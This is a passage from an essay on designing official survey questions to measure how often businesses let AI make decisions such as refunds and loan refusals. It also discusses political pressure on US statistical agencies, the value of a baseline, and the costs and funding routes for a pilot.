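The survey exists because of public concern, but its questions are about events and its classification follows published rules. A survey on delegation could work the same way. Birch's owner would report whether anyone approved the refunds, and statisticians would decide whether the case met their definition of delegated decision authority.

The crime survey also shows that tactful questions can lead to undercounting. In its early years, interviewers did not ask directly about rape, partly because officials thought this unsuitable for a government survey. They asked about attacks in general and relied on women to mention it. A redesign in the early 1990s added direct questions, and the estimates rose sharply. An agency that asked only whether AI "assisted" staff with refunds, because "decided" sounded alarming, would probably undercount the refund decisions made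 by AI.

However, nearly everyone agrees that being robbed is bad, while people disagree about automatic refunds. Union membership is a closer comparison. Every year BLS publishes the share of American workers who belong to a union, and some readers welcome a fall while others regret it. BLS asks people whether they are members, not whether workers have lost power, although many people look up the figure to find that out.

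A bigger difference is that victims answer the crime survey, whereas the firms that handed over the decisions would answer a business survey. A lender may not want to admit that nobody reads its loan applications. In the EU, data-protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, so an honest answer could mean admitting a breach. Neutral wording can't remove that fear, but the agency's promise to use the answers only for statistics helps if firms believe it.

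### A loaded question in neutral terms

A careless draft of a survey question might be "How much human control over important decisions has this business lost to AI in the past year?", with the answers "a little", "some" and "a great deal", and almost every part of it contains an assumption.

| Wording | What it assumes | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "lost" | Something changed, and for the worse | Ask about the present in each round and calculate the change |
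| "human control" | Everyone means the same thing by control | Ask whether an employee approved the answer |
| "important decisions" | The firm and the agency agree on what is important | Name the decision |
| "to AI" | AI caused the change | Ask in a follow-up what made the decision |
| "a little" to "a great deal" | Every firm has lost some control | Include "always" and "never" |

The survey question could be, "Between [date] and [date], when this business granted or refused a refund, had an employee approved the answer before the customer received it?" The answer options would be "always", "usually", "sometimes", "never", "no refund requests" and "do not know". The question covers both granted and refused refunds because asking only about refusals would suggest that software mainly harms customers. Birch would answer "never", and a shop that had gone back to clerks would answer "always".

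The agency would also have to choose a name for the result. "Refunds approved by an employee" describes it, while "human control rate" brings the assumption back. Names can cause disputes even when the questions stay the same. In 2006 the US Department of Agriculture changed its label for the worst-off households in its food survey from "food insecurity with hunger" to "very low food security". It said the survey measured households' access to food, not hunger itself, but critics accused it of using a softer phrase to hide hunger.

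The neutral question misses a good deal. The overloaded clerk's employer would answer "always", although she approves most refunds without understanding them. The answer also doesn't show whether a firm could take the decisions back. This matters most to Kulveit and colleagues, because in their worst case people no longer can. The question also leaves out everyone outside the firm. A shop can report who approved its refunds, but not whether voters have less say than they did ten years ago.

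So an agency could supply one part of a measure of human influence, and researchers would have to argue about the rest in their own names. Poverty statistics already work this way. The Census Bureau publishes a rate, and others argue about what it means. If a newspaper reported the refund figure as proof that people were losing control, the UN principles would entitle the agency to correct the newspaper's claim.

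### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

Political pressure is a separate problem, because a government can punish an agency for a neutral figure. On 1 August 2025, BLS reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimate of the jobs added in May and June by 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours and claimed that she had faked the numbers, according to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. There is no evidence that she did. BLS routinely revises its job figures as more employers respond, though these revisions were unusually large.

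Smith reports in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency* that the commissioner serves a four-year term and is the only political appointee in an agency of about 2,000 people. The fixed term did not protect McEntarfer. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a BLS critic from a conservative think tank, but withdrew the nomination in September after economists criticized Antoni and some Republican senators opposed him. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026.

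BLS kept publishing unwelcome figures in the meantime. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that BLS announced job losses in some months. On the morning of the Senate vote, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer losing her job. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that BLS would explain it to the public in advance.

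The damage is easier to see in BLS's capacity to develop new questions, since more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Before dismissing McEntarfer, the administration had also disbanded boards that advised BLS and the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, on economic data. The Census Bureau had taken its draft AI questions to an advisory committee in December 2024, so outsiders probably now have one less way to suggest a question about whether people or AI make decisions.

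Statistical agencies could face further political pressure. The administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Mutikani quotes Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, who fears that the government will include statisticians, although they don't make policy. The American Statistical Association reports that a political appointee, George Cook, became acting director of the Census Bureau in September 2025. That month the Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its yearly food insecurity reports. It called them politicised, although the survey's questions were about facts such as skipped meals.

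None of this can explain why the second AI supplement had no question about delegation. The Census Bureau finished that form in July 2025, before the dismissal. The European survey has the same gap, and Trump has no authority over Eurostat. The Census Bureau also hasn't avoided awkward subjects since the dismissal. In September 2026 it proposed permanent questions on whether AI affects firms' total employment and hiring, and the answers could embarrass an administration that promotes the technology. Pressure may still have made officials more cautious in ways that leave no record.

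### Who controls the wording

The Trust Regulation, as adopted in 2024, gives the Census Bureau control over its own methods and requires its parent department to allow this. Two orders in 2026 show how far this rule protects the bureau in practice.

A Commerce Department order banned "noise infusion" at the U.S. Census Bureau, a method that makes small random changes to published figures so that nobody can work out what a particular person or firm reported. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports complaints at a public session that the order had bypassed the public comment and expert review that usually come before such a large change. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls the order a positive shift in how it balances confidentiality, accuracy and the availability of data, but acknowledges tradeoffs. If few respondents in a small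 industry give an answer such as "never", the Bureau might now have to withhold a figure that it could once have published with noise added.

The other was the executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The order, as published in Hindustan Times, leaves intact any authority that the law gives an agency, so the Bureau could have argued that a survey question was a statistical method and that it could choose the wording itself. If it did, it did so privately, since the public explanation that Willison quotes cites only the order. Businesses received the new wording 20 days after Trump signed the order, too soon for the 30 days of public comment that the Bureau promises on substantive changes.

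The Bureau did keep some control. The survey question still mentions the old name, although under the order the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of that name in any applicable setting. Respondents would have been far more confused without that reminder.

The new name is also clearly loaded. According to the order, it captures the "promise" and "potential" of the technology. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes a White House fact sheet that says the name "conveys the true capabilities" of the systems now in development. Anyone who objects that a question about "human control lost to AI" would not be neutral, because it presents the technology as a threat, should also object to a question about "Super Intelligence", which presents it as a triumph and is already in an official survey.

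## Whether official figures on delegation would be worth the cost

Someone would have to persuade an agency to ask even a neutral question. The people most likely to try are researchers who fear that AI is taking influence away from humans, and they could spend the months it would take on other work. Some of them also doubt that they would learn much about this risk from counts of AI use.

### When AI writes all the code

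*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, objects that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, for example, they would not necessarily have lost any important power, and many would be glad to get more done. The post suggests combining figures on AI use with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular way or industry.

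Asking who reviews AI's work would answer part of this objection. Suppose AI writes every line of code at three software companies, Elm, Fir and Gorse. Elm's engineers read and understand each change, and rewrite some. Fir's engineers approve each change within seconds. At Gorse, changes go live without anyone looking at them. All three would answer "yes" to the Census Bureau's main AI question. A question about whether an employee approved changes before they took effect would distinguish Gorse from the other two. The earlier draft question, on whether employees usually looked at the details first, might distinguish Fir from Elm.

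A question about whether employees can undo the AI's changes would be less useful. All three companies could truthfully answer yes, because programmers routinely keep old versions of their code. The post compares this power to a remote control for the universe whose buttons nobody has explained. Gorse's engineers can reverse a change, but they don't know what else that will break.

It would be more useful to ask, "If this business had to stop using AI for this work, how long would its own staff need to take over?" Elm might say a week and Gorse a year. This question is closer to the outcome that worries people most, permanent disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough.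 But managers would be guessing about something they have never tried, and no survey could show that a loss was permanent. Many firms couldn't run their payroll without software either, and few people would call that disempowerment.

Another problem is that the same system can empower one person and disempower another. Birch's owner has his evenings free again, but a customer with an unusual complaint has nobody to persuade. A business survey reaches only the owner, so researchers would still need the interviews that the post recommends, including some with customers.

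Reading what people ask AI to do is another way to get such evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people were giving up their own judgement. In some, AI wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the user's values, and the user seemed to follow the scripts word for word. In others, users treated AI as an authority figure. In data from user feedback, conversations that could disempower people became more common over time, though the reason is uncertain. A count of AI users would not distinguish these people from someone who asked for a spelling check.

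Some reviewers notice a mistake and still let it through. A comment under the forum post points out that staff may be unwilling to act on a problem because of who would be liable, or may act too slowly. Planting errors to test the staff would miss this. Espinal Maya suggests asking whether a firm has a procedure for settling disagreements between employees and AI, which could help. A respondent could check the answer in a document. It would show only that a procedure exists, but employees without one have good reason not to raise a problem.

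### What a baseline is worth

Statistical agencies could not wait until 2030 to collect data on delegation in 2026, because managers would not remember whether a person or an AI had decided on refunds four years earlier. If the first official figure appeared in 2030 and showed that 40% of AI-using firms delegated decisions, nobody could tell whether the share had doubled within a year or had been high for a decade.

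The regulation of lead in petrol shows how much a baseline can matter. From 1976 to 1980 the US National Center for Health Statistics measured the lead in the blood of almost 10,000 people as part of a health survey. The average level fell by more than a third, roughly in step with the amount of lead that refiners put in petrol, and it fell further than the government's models had predicted. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency was considering looser limits on lead. The blood figures played a large part in its decision to tighten them instead, and in 1985 it ordered a further cut of about 90%.

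The survey teams were already drawing blood for other tests, so the lead test was added to an existing survey, as a question on delegation would be. It also mattered that they measured lead in people, because officials already knew how much leaded petrol Americans were buying, which is a little like knowing how many firms use AI. But the case for measuring lead was stronger. Doctors agreed that lead was poisonous, whereas people disagree about whether delegation is harmful. The government could also order a small number of refiners to stop adding lead, while thousands of software suppliers make delegation possible.

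An official baseline would be more valuable for being national and independent, because both sides of the debate over new rules would find it harder to dismiss. At present, supporters can cite EY's finding that 41% of organisations have AI agents that make or approve material decisions, and opponents can cite the British regulators' finding that 2% of financial firms have broadly autonomous agents.

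Estimates of what AI can do are a poor substitute for official figures on delegation, since firms don't always delegate what they could. Espinal Maya cites research on managers who may refuse to hand decisions to AI even when it is more accurate, because staff who no longer decide have less reason to think hard. Their firms could lag years behind the technology, and only a survey of what firms do would reveal the lag.

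### Decisions the figure could change

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of important decisions, and taxes on the revenue that AI generates. A delegation figure would not help much with the tax, because officials would need to know how much money AI brings in to set or collect it. It could help with the oversight laws. If a survey showed that many lenders refused loan applications no employee had read, but that few employers rejected job applicants this way, a legislature could start with lending.

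The figure could also show whether such a law was working. Kulveit and colleagues warn that competition gives firms an incentive to delegate regardless of the law. If a country required a person to approve every loan refusal, and the share of lenders that left refusals to AI fell only from 30% to 28%, officials would know that they needed inspections or a different law.

Researchers might change their plans too. If delegation stayed flat for five years while AI use doubled, those who fear a gradual loss of influence would have a reason to put their effort elsewhere. The figures would be much less useful to them if they could only confirm that fear.

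A simple test of whether the figure is worth its cost uses four quantities. Write *p* for the chance that the figure changes a decision, *t* for the chance that it arrives in time, *G* for the gain from the better decision and *C* for the cost of getting the figure. It is worth having if

*ptG* > *C*.

With invented values of 2% for *p*, 50% for *t* and $250,000 for *C*, the better decision would have to be worth more than $25 million. A sensible law on loan refusals could be worth that much to borrowers.

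The test is too easy for anyone who thinks human extinction is at stake, because *G* becomes so large that almost any project passes, including bad ones. A funder would do better to ask what else the same $250,000 could buy, such as research on keeping powerful AI systems under control, and that comparison is much closer.

### What it would cost

Delay lowers *t*. The second AI supplement took 11 months to go from an advisory committee to the first businesses, partly because of the government shutdown. In a little over half that time, the share of Anthropic's research led by AI grew more than twentyfold. An official survey would be far too slow to track AI developers, but ordinary businesses change more gradually. The share of American firms using AI rose by about 7 percentage points in the year to autumn 2026, so a figure published a year late would still describe them fairly well.

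Space is short on both the American and the European forms, so a new question may also displace an existing one. If a question on delegation replaced one on AI and jobs, researchers worried about people losing influence might lose as much as they gained, because people's influence depends partly on employers needing them.

The most serious drawback is that firms could learn to deny delegating decisions because that answer looks safer. Suppose the share of firms that delegate rises from 10% to 20% to 30% over three survey rounds, while newspaper reports of unfair refusals by software cause the proportion of those firms that admit it to fall from 80% to 50% to 30%. If no firm wrongly says yes, the published figures would be 8%, 10% and 9%. Delegation would have tripled while the official series showed almost no change, and opponents of regulation could cite the series as proof that delegation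 was not growing.

That risk grows if lawmakers attach consequences to the number. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefit become available when a state's unemployment rate passes a level set in law. This works because one household's answer hardly affects the rate. A law that imposed new duties on an industry once its delegation rate reached 20% would give every firm and trade association there a reason to discourage honest answers. The figure would therefore be safer as evidence in a debate than as a legal trigger.

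### Who works on this and who might pay

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the problem as potentially very important. The profile is "exploratory", and its writers are very uncertain how likely the scenarios are and which interventions would be best. Measuring and monitoring comes first in their list of possible approaches, which they take from Kulveit and colleagues. They also give reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing, including that there may be no good solutions, in which case official figures on delegation would only record the disempowerment.

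Two people who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* differ on how ready the field is. Duvenaud wrote in an online discussion that it was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on AI systems that turn against their developers. In the post *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, another co-author lists studies that others could take up and estimates that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. Both could be right, since the field may have few large programmes ready for funding but plenty of small studies. For example, interviewing eight business owners about one draft question, at 45 minutes each, would take six hours plus the time to write it up.

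Few people seem to be doing this work. *Who's in Charge?*, which appeared only in January 2026, calls itself the first systematic, large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. AHA Labs claims that science still has no reliable way to measure gradual disempowerment. The group wants to build monitoring tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but nothing described so far contradicts the claim.

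Statistical agencies may not neglect these decisions for long. If automated refusals became a big news story, the agencies might start asking about them without any encouragement, much as the Census Bureau responded to demand for figures on AI and jobs. Outside effort would then add only the years of data before that happened, but those years would provide the baseline.

Funding is available for related work. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced seed grants of up to £200,000 for each of 20 projects on protecting critical infrastructure and systems such as financial markets and healthcare. Coefficient Giving, a private funder, has invited proposals on AI governance, including research projects, but excludes work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A survey about refunds and loans would qualify only if the applicants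 argued that it could give early warning of a catastrophe. A statistical agency might then hesitate to adopt a question that its sponsors had justified in those terms. Universities, which paid for most of the 2021 management survey, would be less awkward partners.

### Four routes

The table compares four ways to get a figure. The dates are based on an assumed start in early 2027, and the cost of the pilot is also an assumption.

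| Route | Extra cost | First results | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question in a BTOS supplement | About $27,000 of businesses' time, plus staff | 2028 at the earliest | A national share of AI-using firms that delegate, with few checks on the answers |
| A module in the management survey (MOPS) | Little if a new round goes ahead anyway, or about $1.6 million to run one | 2029 or later | Detailed answers from factories, which researchers can link to productivity |
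| A regulator's survey | Staff time at the regulator and the firms | 2028, if the British survey stays biennial | Answers that supervisors can follow up, for finance only |
| A privately funded pilot | About $250,000 | Within a year | Tested wording and a rough error rate, but no official figure |

The BTOS question offers the most for the money. Its $27,000 cost is the value of one minute of time at each of the roughly 38,160 AI-using firms that would see it. But an untested question could go as badly wrong as the BLS questions on app work. The timing also depends on the Census Bureau, which proposed its next supplement in September 2026. If the Bureau makes only small changes to that proposal, a question on delegation would have to wait for the following supplement.

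A module in MOPS is the weakest choice unless the Bureau finds money for another round, because someone would have to pay for a whole survey to learn about factories alone. The British regulators already ask about particular decisions, and could improve the next edition of their survey by linking the ratings of autonomy and materiality that they published separately in 2024.

A private pilot could start soonest, because the Paperwork Reduction Act doesn't apply to surveys that no federal agency conducts or sponsors. Suppose 1,500 firms that use AI fill in the form at $100 each, including the cost of finding them, and researchers visit 100 firms that don't delegate decisions to AI, at $1,000 per visit. If 10 of those 100 had wrongly reported delegating, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. That range is narrow enough to reject a bad question but too wide to correct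 an official series, where a difference of two percentage points matters.

Agencies sometimes adopt measures that outsiders developed. In 2004 the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed manufacturers by telephone about their management. The Census Bureau's first management survey, which they helped to design, covered 2010. A six-year gap would be too long for AI, but the Bureau can add questions to the BTOS much faster than it can create a new survey.

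The cheapest first step is the undergraduate-sized project, in which someone would interview eight business owners, revise the question and send it to the Bureau the next time it invites comments. If the Bureau turned the question down, a funder could use its reply to decide whether a $250,000 pilot would settle the Bureau's doubts.
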